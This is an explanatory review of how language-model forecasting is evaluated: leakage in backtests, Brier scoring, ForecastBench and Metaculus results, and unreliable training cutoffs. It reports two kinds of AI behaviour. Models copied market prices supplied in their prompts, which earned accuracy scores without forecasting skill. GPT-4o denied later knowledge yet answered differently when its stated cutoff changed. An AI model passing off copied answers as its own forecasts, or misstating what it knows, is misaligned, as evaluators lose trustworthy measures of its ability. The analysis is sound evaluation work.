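# Retrospective and prospective evaluation of forecasting by language models

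## What a forecasting test measures and how answers can leak

Language models can put a probability on a future event, such as a central bank raising interest rates next month. A forecasting test collects many such probabilities and compares them with what happened. In a *live test* (prospective evaluation), researchers collect forecasts while the questions are still open and score them once the questions resolve. In a *backtest* (retrospective evaluation, or pastcasting), they have the model forecast questions that have already resolved, as if the date were earlier. The weakness of a backtest is that the answers already exist on the web and perhaps in the model's training data. *Leakage* is any route by which information from after that earlier date reaches the forecast.

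Developers want feedback within hours. A backtest provides it, while a live tournament takes a few months to show whether a change helped, as FutureSearch, a company that builds a forecasting agent, describes in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). The public wants to know whether claims of human-level forecasting are true, and a score improved by leaked answers is not evidence that they are.

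### One question, from opening to resolution

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) built FABench, a backtest of 287 questions, all asked as of 1 July 2026. In one, the model must give the probability that UK economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will come out above 0.6%, the initial figure for the first quarter.

*Resolution* means settling a question as yes, no or a number, by a rule the question's writers set in advance. Here the rule uses the first estimate from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), due on 13 August. *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026), which the ONS published that day, put growth at 0.4%. The question resolved No, which a scorer records as 0 (a Yes would be 1).

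The rule needs to name the first estimate because the ONS keeps revising its figures for three years, and the average size of the change between the first and final estimates is 0.27 percentage points. Growth missed the threshold by only 0.2 points, so if the rule didn't specify which estimate to use, a revision of ordinary size could change the answer in 2029.

1 July is the *forecast date*, written t0. The model must make its forecast without access to anything published after that date. The cutoff depends on when information was published, even if the event it describes happened earlier. By 1 July the second quarter was over and its growth was settled, but the ONS had not yet published an estimate. A forecaster at t0 could fairly use the first-quarter figures, business surveys and other people's predictions for the second quarter.

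### How a model makes its forecast

In the simplest set-up, the model gets one prompt and answers from what it learned in training. Wang and colleagues' prompt contains the forecast date, the question, some background, the resolution rule and an instruction to forecast as if it were that date. The model returns a number between 0 and 1 and a short rationale.

A model with search works as an agent, choosing each step itself. It writes a query, reads the results, opens a few pages and searches again. In FABench, it may do this up to 100 times per question before it commits to a probability. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), a backtest built on prediction markets, has the model write down between rounds how confident it is and what evidence it still lacks. The search ends when the model is confident, when new queries stop turning up anything useful, or when the budget runs out.

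Access to search can reverse a model's forecast. Wang and colleagues asked models whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate on 16 July. Without search, the models extrapolated from a long series of holds and gave another hold a probability of 60 to 83%. With search, they found a split vote in the rate-setting committee, guidance from the governor and accelerating inflation, and none gave a hold more than 30%. The bank raised the rate. Running the same model on the same questions with and without search measures what the evidence adds to what the model already knew.

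A model's knowledge ends roughly at its *training cutoff*, the date after which its training data is said to contain nothing. Developers do not all define the cutoff the same way. Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most complete. For this model both fall in June 2026. Where the two dates differ, a backtest has to use the training data cutoff, because the model may have patchy knowledge of the months after the "reliable" date, which can include an answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) add in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish these dates to tell users where answers become unreliable, not as a guarantee for people who run forecasting tests.

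### The Brier score

Most of these tests use a score that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts. The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y:

Brier = (p − y)²

Lower is better, 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. Over many questions, researchers take the mean. Three forecasts of the UK growth question come out like this:

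| Probability given to Yes | Score as the question resolved (No) | Score if it had resolved Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |
| 50% | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 |
| 90% | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 the mark that any useful forecaster has to beat.

The squaring is there for a reason. Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of Yes is 30% and who considers reporting some other number f. By that forecaster's own lights, the expected score is

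0.3(1 − f)² + 0.7f² = (f − 0.3)² + 0.21

and this is smallest when f is exactly 0.3. Shading the forecast down to 0 raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30, and hedging up to 50% raises it to 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper: stating one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected result. The plain distance between forecast and outcome lacks the property, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. With the same 30% belief, the expected distance is 0.3 + 0.4f, which is smallest at f = 0, so a forecaster who wanted to win would claim certainty.

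The 0.21 left over in the formula is the part of the score that even a forecaster with exactly the right probability cannot remove. For an event with true probability q, it equals q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event that is 99% certain. A Brier score therefore reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as the skill of the forecaster, so scores from two different question sets are weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Researchers can address this with a *paired comparison*, where two systems forecast the same questions and are compared by their score difference on each one.

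Squared probabilities are hard to read, so two benchmarks, FABench and the live benchmark ForecastBench, also report the *Brier Index*:

Brier Index = 100(1 − √Brier)

Higher is better on this index. Always saying 50% gives 50, perfect foresight gives 100, and complete confidence in the wrong answer every time gives 0. A Brier score of 0.086 becomes 70.6, which is also the index of a forecaster who says 70.6% for every event that happens and 29.4% for every event that does not. The index differs from the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right, though it is easy to misread it that way. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not is on the right side of 50% every time but gets an index of 51.

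The index is not strictly proper, although Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that it was, and readers corrected them. On a single question it reduces to the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasters for overstating their certainty. The problem shrinks as the number of questions grows, and with ten independent questions the best strategy is already very close to honest forecasting. It doesn't affect the rankings, because both benchmarks average the Brier scores before converting them. Scores still depend on how hard the questions are, so a 58 on FABench and a 68 on ForecastBench are not comparable.

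### Human baselines

To show whether a model forecasts as well as people do, a test needs human forecasts of the same questions. Prediction markets readily supply them. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. The *market price* at t0 is therefore a human forecast based on the same public information the model had. Wang and colleagues linked 54 of their questions to the prediction market Polymarket and used the price about a minute before t0. This baseline is stronger when many people have put money behind the price. For the questions Wang and colleagues took directly from Polymarket, the total traded over the life of the market ranged from $732 to $40.5 million, with a median of about $10,400.

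*Superforecasters*, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, are a more demanding comparison. Their time is expensive and their forecasts become outdated. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters' predictions dated from 2024, and the institute used a statistical extrapolation to bring the comparison up to date. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that some models may only be repeating the market. It cited the institute's own earlier finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its objection is sound because a model that has seen the human forecast can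 match it without any skill of its own. The newest live result is also inconclusive. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus finished ahead of the ten best bots, but by a margin well within chance.

### Four dates

Whether an answer can leak depends largely on the order of four dates: the training cutoff, the forecast date t0, the resolution date, and the test date, when the model runs.

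| Design | Order of the dates |
|---|---|
| Live test | training cutoff; forecast date and test date together; resolution |
| Backtest on events after training | training cutoff; forecast date; resolution; test date |
| Backtest on events before the cutoff | forecast date; resolution; training cutoff; test date |

The training data for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ends in April 2026. The forecast date for the UK growth question was 1 July, and the question resolved on 13 August. OpenAI didn't release the model until September, so people outside the company could run it on the question in September at the earliest, too late for a live test on 1 July. The backtest could still use the question, and the outcome came four months after the model's training data ended.

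In a live test, the outcome cannot leak because nobody has published it yet, so the model can search the ordinary web. In a backtest, the ordinary web is full of answers, so the researcher has to give the model an older version. Some researchers put a date filter on a normal search engine. Others use a *frozen snapshot*, a stored copy of web pages or search results that stays the same in every run. For instance, FutureSearch's benchmark Bench to the Future serves pages that its makers saved before each question resolved. Ye and colleagues use an archive of Reddit that records when each post was created, and return only posts from before t0.

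### Three conditions for a valid backtest

A backtest measures forecasting only if the model has not learned the outcome, all the evidence it reads was public by t0, and nobody used knowledge of the outcome to choose or word the questions.

*Memory leakage* breaks the condition on what the model has learned. A model asked today who would win the 2022 World Cup names Argentina with near-certainty, whatever date the prompt tells it to imagine. A model can learn the answer even if the question never appeared in its training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) explains that later events both settle the outcome and shape what people write afterwards. For example, a model trained on text from late August 2026 could learn from a column about interest rates that UK growth had slowed.

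New models tend to have later cutoffs, so a backtest question that is fair for one model may be unfair for its successor. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 has a cutoff of February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, its successor, Haiku 5.5, has a cutoff of June 2026. An election in March 2026 is therefore a fair backtest question for Haiku 4.5 but not for Haiku 5.5.

Researchers disagree about whether a question is clean when the model's training cutoff falls between t0 and the resolution. Zhang and Stadie count it as clean because the outcome cannot be in the training data. Wang and colleagues require t0 to come after the cutoff. The stricter rule is better if the aim is to learn what a forecaster could have said at t0, because a model trained on data through the end of July could use a month of later economic news to answer a question posed on July 1.

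*Retrieval leakage* breaks the condition on evidence through the pages or search results that the model gets. An article on the British economy from June may carry a sidebar with August's headlines, or its publisher may have updated the text without changing the date at the top. *Ranking leakage* is a subtler form in which each page is old, but a search engine influenced by later events chooses or orders the pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to the time before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. Hardly anyone looking up this very large city in 2018 would have wanted its virology institute. The covid pandemic made that page important, so the order of the results can give the model a clue about the pandemic even if no page mentions it.

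*Question-set leakage* breaks the condition on how the questions came about, and it can reveal answers even to a model with no search and no memory of the event. In the UK growth question, the threshold of 0.6% came from a fixed rule, the latest first estimate before t0. Someone writing the question in late August from a news report on the ONS release might instead have asked "Will growth slow to 0.4%?", and a model could guess Yes from the oddly exact number. The choice of events can also leak answers. Newspapers report what happened far more often than what failed to happen, so a model that leaned towards Yes on questions drawn from news reports would score better. Even careful builders find this condition hard to keep. In FABench's first release, the agents that wrote the economics questions saw only sources dated before t0, but those that wrote about sports, culture, weather and geopolitics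 searched the open web and wrote some of their questions with the outcomes visible.

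## Live tests on questions still open

The July 2026 finding that models had probably caught up with superforecasters came from ForecastBench, a live test that has run since 2024. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave three reasons for building it. A backtest becomes unusable for new models once their training cutoffs pass the dates of its questions. The cutoffs are only estimates, and later stages of training may add newer knowledge. Developers also have a financial interest in exaggerating their models' accuracy. The test therefore uses only open questions, and new ones are added continually.

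### How ForecastBench works

Half of each round consists of *market questions*, which the institute takes from four forecasting platforms: Manifold, Polymarket, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are *dataset questions*, which software writes by filling templates with data from Wikipedia, Yahoo Finance, the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, and ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests. One dataset question from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre medley world record a month later. A market question from the same round was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

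A program adds new questions to a bank every night, and every two weeks the institute draws a round from it. The first rounds had 1,000 questions, half of them pairs of events for which a model had to give the probability of every combination. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the smaller version of October 2025, with 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. A market question requires one probability, while a dataset question requires up to eight, for dates from 7 days to ten years ahead. In the original timetable, the institute fixes the questions ten days before the forecast date to leave time for surveying people, but sends them to the model teams only 24 hours before that date so that nobody can answer them all by hand.

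Scores are updated nightly. A dataset forecast is scored when its date comes, but a market question can stay open for years, so Karger and colleagues gave open market questions a provisional score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. If a model said 40% and the crowd has since moved to 70%, the provisional score is (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The final score will be 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. The justification is that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. But a provisional score measures agreement with the crowd, so a model that copied the crowd's forecast scores very well until that forecast changes.

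Entrants join at different times and answer different rounds, some easier than others. Since October 2025 the institute has corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score:

adjusted score = (p − y)² − difficulty

For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the forecast date. If the price was 30% and the event happened, the difficulty is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. A model that forecast 40% has a Brier score of 0.36. Its adjusted score is 0.36 minus the difficulty, or −0.13, and a negative score means it beat the market. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of one part for the forecaster and one for the question, with all the parts estimated together from everyone's forecasts.

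The overall score is a simple average of the market score and the dataset score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the leaderboard's code and data, points out that the human baseline therefore gives the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions as much weight as their 521 resolved dataset forecasts.

A preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, lists a new system once at least 225 of its questions have resolved, usually about 10 days after it first submits. The main leaderboard, called the tournament leaderboard, adds a system after 50 days. GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear there on 20 October. Rankings can still change after 50 days. According to Dominus, the institute's own stability analysis found that only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay in that quarter.

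### From a clear human lead to likely parity

Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public to forecast a set of 200 questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's median and 0.122 for the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap between the superforecasters and the model was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Those models are long out of date, but it still matters that the best of them had the market price in their prompts. Without it, the top model score was 0.136.

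By October 2025, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081, and the public's median had dropped from second place to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend linearly and expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026. A few months later, Kučinskas and colleagues repeated the extrapolation with the Brier Index and got May 2027, with a 95% range from April 2026 to May 2028.

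The announcement came in July 2026, near the early end of that range. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information on each and combines the forecasts of several models. The Forecasting Research Institute tested the hypothesis that this system and the superforecasters are equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that two equally good forecasters would end up at least this far apart, in the same direction, in 41% of such tests. The data fit equal accuracy well but would also fit a modest lead for either side. The institute wrote that the overlapping confidence intervals suggest parity more than an AI lead.

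The models did best on dataset questions, where 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Much of the work on these questions is looking up figures and calculating how often something has happened before, which makes the result less surprising. Market questions call for more judgment about one-off events, and in July Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on those too.

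Good Judgment objected mainly that the human forecasts were old, and the institute itself had warned that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone". Karger and colleagues' account partly contradicts this. The experiment lasted nine days, and about halfway through, the superforecasters began to see and discuss one another's forecasts. But they did not keep revising their forecasts as news came in, and Good Judgment considers such revision essential to the method.

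Good Judgment's third objection was that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really dataset questions. This objection is weaker because forecasting the answer still takes judgment about form, fitness and opponents, even though a sports database can settle the question afterwards.

In another respect, the comparison favored the crowd. A reader of the institute's October 2025 post objected that it compared a single model with the crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. Cassi's system combines several models, so by July 2026 the comparison was between a group of models and a crowd.

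The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace the extrapolation with a direct comparison. No results seem to be out as of early December. In November, FutureSearch, which competes on the tournament leaderboard, reported that the leaderboard had 506 entries and that the leader had a Brier Index of 69.5.

### Other live tests

Metaculus has the better comparison with humans because it has recruited a new panel of forecasters for successive seasons of its bot tournaments. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describe the January to April 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, all due to resolve between January and May. A new question opened every two hours and closed after an hour and a half. Ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", answered 99 of the same questions and had three days for each. The bots forecast in the last hour and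 a half of that window, so both sides had nearly the same news. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It chose the ten bots for the comparison by their results on the other questions, so no bot could be selected because of luck on the shared ones.

On a yes-or-no question that resolves Yes, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

and a No works the same way with the probabilities of No. Zero is a tie. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it. The bots scored −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, then −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two of 2025. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25, and in the summer season, which Wilson reported on 1 December, −0.26 with a p-value of 0.935. Almost all of the gap had closed within a year. Individual Pros still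 stood out, since four of the ten beat every single bot, and a team made of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best, at −12.08.

A bot also led the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, where people and bots answer the same questions. In August, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places. He works with a company that builds forecasting bots, but a year earlier he had written that models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

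Shorter tournaments are far noisier. Metaculus also runs MiniBench, which starts a new round every two weeks. FutureSearch's record of the eleven rounds scored between June and October 2026 lists nine different winners. FutureSearch's own bot won three rounds and came 17th in another. The bots and their competitors change from round to round, but luck must account for a good part of the variation in results.

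*FutureX* (Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a weekly test of systems that search the web. It draws its questions from 195 websites, and the version of the paper published in 2026 evaluates 25 models and agents. Entrants submit on Wednesdays. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes the scoring as of March 2026. The four levels of difficulty, which range from multiple choice with a few options to open-ended questions about volatile quantities, count for 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the total.

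Prophet Arena gives every model the same evidence, collected in advance for each question, according to *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026). Differences in scores therefore reflect how well the models reason from that evidence, not how well they would have searched for it. Its makers score models against the market and give less weight to questions whose outcomes are nearly certain according to market prices. Foresight-32B, a small model whose developer had trained it on past questions, surprisingly reached first place on Prophet Arena's sports leaderboard, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses.

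The 2026 football World Cup provided 104 questions that were resolved very soon after the forecasts were made. Before each match, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok searched the web and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. All four favoured the same result in 92% of the matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. *WorldCup Arena* (Zhenran Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test on the same tournament, in which every model got the same briefing. The margins were again narrow, and the top and bottom of the ranking were stable while the order in the middle kept changing. A single tournament is a poor way to rank models that agree this closely.

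### Copying the market price

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says ForecastBench involves "no risk of training contamination". This is true of the outcomes, but it does not rule out the copying that Good Judgment objected to.

On the tournament leaderboard, the prompt for each market question includes the market price from the day the institute fixed the question set. Bastani and colleagues became suspicious when GPT-4.5 ranked first on the market questions, ahead of several newer models. It had submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point.

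Dominus measured how much seeing the market price improves the models' forecasts. The institute runs its own basic models twice on identical questions, with and without the price in the prompt. Their Brier Index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse. This is the firmest result in the analysis, because only the price differs between the two runs.

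The headline result is less well supported. Dominus tested whether each of the 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions by 11 August 2026 had beaten the market. After correcting for the number of tests, because some entrants would win by luck, it found that 442 were worse than the market and none was better. Dominus says the 442 "scored worse than the price they were handed", but the test does not show that, because it uses the price on the forecast date and the price in the prompt was ten days older. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the newer one was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older one.

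Dominus discloses the difference and calculates the score for submitting the older price. That score, the 70.9 above, is the "copier line" of the title. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below the line and 69 scored above it. Dominus did not test those 69 for significance, and some were surely lucky, but the data do not support the claim that nobody beats the price they were shown.

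When Dominus asked about the choice of price, the institute replied that the price on the forecast date is the right comparison because systems on this leaderboard have search tools. That is fair, since these systems can look up the current price, but it also means that removing the price from the prompt would not stop them from copying it. Good Judgment cites a backtest by the *Financial Times* on US interest-rate decisions in which the AI system's explanation of one forecast included the phrase "relied heavily on market-based trackers". In the World Cup test, the share of forecasts that mentioned the betting market ranged from 12% for one model to 100% for another.

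Cassi's system, with an adjusted score of −0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters, with −0.0173 (p = 0.017), came close to beating even the newer price. Dominus doesn't correct either p-value, arguing that other people had singled out both entrants beforehand. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were the yardstick from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out in July because it topped this same leaderboard. Picking the best of hundreds and then testing it on largely the same results makes it look better than it is.

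Even so, Cassi did better on market questions than it would have by copying prices. Its Brier Index was 76.6, and submitting the newer price every time would have scored 72.3. The system must have added something, had some luck, or found a better price elsewhere, for example on a busier market with the same question. The superforecasters scored 75.6, and they had seen the prices too. One of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". The comparison is fair in this respect, but both scores depend heavily on market prices. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little room for improvement.

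In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) tried to measure how much models' forecasts add to the market price. It predicted outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and a model's forecast together, and compared the fit. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, adding the model's forecast improved the fit by about 0.001 nats per forecast, the same as raising the probability of what actually happened from 50% to 50.05%. The improvement showed no upward trend from the models of 2024 to those of 2026. Adding the superforecasters' forecasts improved the fit by about 0.09 nats, roughly the same as raising that probability from 50% to 55%.

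The human figure comes from 23 people in a single round, and Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems itself. A larger problem is that most of the models had only basic prompts and no access to news, so they were very unlikely to know something the market didn't. Systems with research tools did somewhat better, though the authors call that signal fragile. The overall result is a good reason to doubt the scores of models without such tools on market questions, but it is much weaker evidence about a system like Cassi's.

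The same preprint shows why the difficulty adjustment cannot solve the problem. Subtracting the market's score on a question takes the same amount off the score of everyone who answered it, so copiers keep their rank. The adjustment does provide a natural zero, the market's own score. Dominus proposes drawing that line on the leaderboard, which would let readers see who is above it.

### Why scores from different periods are hard to compare

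The superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024. The score that the institute publishes for them has kept moving:

| Published | Superforecasters | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
| Early 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 (Cassi AI's ensemble and xAI's Grok 4.20) |

The first row contains raw Brier scores, and the other two contain scores adjusted for difficulty. The best model appears to get slightly worse between the second and third rows, but a real decline over those months is unlikely.

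Dominus traced the movement on market questions. After subtracting each question's difficulty, the institute adds back the average difficulty of all questions, C, so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score:

Brier Index = 100(1 − √(adjusted score + C))

The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 only because C rose by 37% as harder questions entered the pool. Their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published in April, correctly reported that the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions at the time, by 80.3 to 75.8. On the August scale, they are a point behind Cassi's system, which scores 76.6, but comparing that score with their April index would make them appear to be ahead. The adjusted scores don't have this problem, and Dominus recommends quoting them instead.

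Adjusted scores on dataset questions have their own weakness. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters have no questions in common, so the institute has to link them through models that overlap with both. If an older model trailed the superforecasters by 0.02 in 2024 and trails a newer model by 0.01 on later questions, the newer model is estimated to be 0.01 behind the superforecasters. This estimate is right only if the older model is as good on the later questions as it was on the earlier ones, but its knowledge goes out of date. As its scores worsen, the later questions look harder than they are, and the newer model's adjusted score is too favorable. The institute reduces this error by dropping models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, but each extra link adds uncertainty, and by July 2026 the links spanned two years.

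For market questions, the market price replaces the chain. This assumes that a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that the average forecaster compares best with the market where the market is least certain. An entrant who happens to get many such questions therefore has an advantage. For the superforecasters' mix of questions, the effect was tiny (0.0006).

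### Why questions that resolve soon dominate

ForecastBench collects forecasts up to ten years ahead but can score only those that have resolved. When a system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, its dataset score is based on forecasts for 7 and 30 days ahead, and its market score on the questions that closed in that period. Metaculus's spring questions all had to resolve within about five months of the season's start, and questions about a World Cup match resolve within hours of kick-off. Developers prefer questions that resolve quickly because they want feedback, and organisers need such questions to publish a ranking while the models in it are still in use.

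Questions that resolve early are also unusual. "Will a human set foot on Mars by 2030?" could resolve Yes on any day, but it cannot resolve No until 2030. Early results for such questions therefore contain too many Yes answers, which makes a forecaster that leans towards Yes look better than it will once the deadlines pass. Questions with a fixed date, such as the one about the swimming record, avoid this bias. But a week or a month is often too short for anything to change, so a model can do well on them by predicting the status quo.

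It is unclear whether a model that forecasts next month's figures well can also forecast events three years away, because live tests have been running for only a short time. Of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters received in July 2024, 57 had resolved by August 2026. Their three-year dataset forecasts come due in 2027, and the ten-year ones in 2034.

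## Backtests and what the model already knows

A backtest avoids that wait, but a model's forecasts are free of memory leakage only for events after its training cutoff. This limits how far ahead a backtest can test forecasts. For example, a researcher could ask a current model to forecast the next three years as if it were December 2023 and score the answers the same afternoon, but the model's training data already covers most of that period.

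### How far ahead a clean backtest can look

Call the training cutoff c and the test date T. Under the strict rule that Wang and colleagues follow, the forecast date t0 must not come before the cutoff. The question must also have resolved by the test date, or there is nothing to score:

c ≤ t0 < resolution ≤ T

The horizon of a question is the time from t0 to its resolution. It is longest when t0 falls on the cutoff and the question resolves on the day of the test, so

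longest horizon = T − c

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into its software, which excludes any question that breaks it for a given model. Zhang and Stadie's looser rule, which only requires the outcome to come after the cutoff, has the same limit. It allows an earlier t0, but the model's training data covers the news up to c, so the part of the forecast period it doesn't cover is still at most T − c.

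For a test run on 5 December 2026, counting from the end of the cutoff month, the limits are:

| Model | Training cutoff | Longest clean horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | June 2025 (estimated) | 17 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 10 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 7 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 5 months |

The second and third dates come from the developers' own pages, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. FutureSearch lists the dates for GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Opus 5.

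Few questions have horizons near the limit, because a question with horizon h has to open between c and T − h. For GPT-6 Astra, a six-month question must open between 30 April and 5 June, while a one-month question can open as late as 5 November. A clean backtest therefore consists mostly of short-range questions, much like the live tests.

When several models answer the same questions, c is the latest of their cutoffs. A researcher testing GLM-5.3-Flash alone can use questions from a 17-month period. Adding Claude Fable 5.1 shortens that period to five months for both models. The researcher could instead give each model its own questions, but would then lose the paired comparison.

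The window for backtesting grows by a day every day and shrinks whenever a newer model is added to the comparison. Paleka and colleagues observed in 2025 that it was shrinking overall, because training cutoffs were moving closer to release dates and developers were replacing models faster. They warn that backtesting might become impossible if developers began updating models continuously. An older model has a longer window. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of August 2023 for Claude Opus 3, which would allow questions with a three-year horizon today, but the result would describe a model from early 2024.

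### Autocast, a question set that expired

Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) introduced Autocast, one of the first large backtests for language models, in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*. They collected 6,707 questions from three forecasting platforms and more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date, so that a model's search would return only articles from before a question closed. They tested versions of T5 and GPT-2 on questions that resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022, after those models came out. The best model got 65% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 92% for the crowd's last forecast before closing and 50% for guessing.

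Zou and colleagues warned that a model trained on data from after mid-2021 would not be forecasting faithfully, and *AutoCast++* (2023) repeated the warning a year later. By then it already applied to widely used models. OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo is September 2021, which is within Autocast's test year, and its stated cutoff for GPT-4o is October 2023, after the test year ended. The news archive still keeps later articles out of the search results, but that no longer helps when the model may have learned the outcome in training.

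### Why stated cutoffs are unreliable

So far we have treated c as a known date. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, states the usual assumption that a model cannot have learned about events after c in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Ma and colleagues are more careful and call the stated cutoff an "operational proxy".

Paleka and colleagues give an example of a model that may have learned about events after its stated cutoff. Both OpenAI's documentation and the model's own answers give October 2023 as the knowledge cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the model denies having any later information. Asked when Biden met Xi in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When Paleka and colleagues added a system prompt (the hidden instruction that precedes a conversation) giving the cutoff as November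 2023, it answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. That meeting was not announced until 8 November, after the cutoff in OpenAI's documentation.

In a footnote, they say they cannot confirm this as leakage. Newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in early October, and the model could have guessed the most likely date. The doubt is justified, since one answer that could have been guessed is weak evidence of leakage. But the example does show that a model's denial of knowledge is poor evidence of ignorance, because the same model gave two different answers depending on what the prompt said about its cutoff.

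Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, measured cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, around seven for each week. The answers were hard to guess, such as the date of an actor's death. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct answer, and an algorithm looked for the dates at which the average score dropped. Some models had more than one drop:

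| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Drops in measured knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on those up to December 2024 and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two drops correspond to different stages of training. Asking models for their cutoffs is unreliable. When FutureSearch estimated cutoffs for three models whose makers publish none, two of the models gave dates that were months off and the third never answered.

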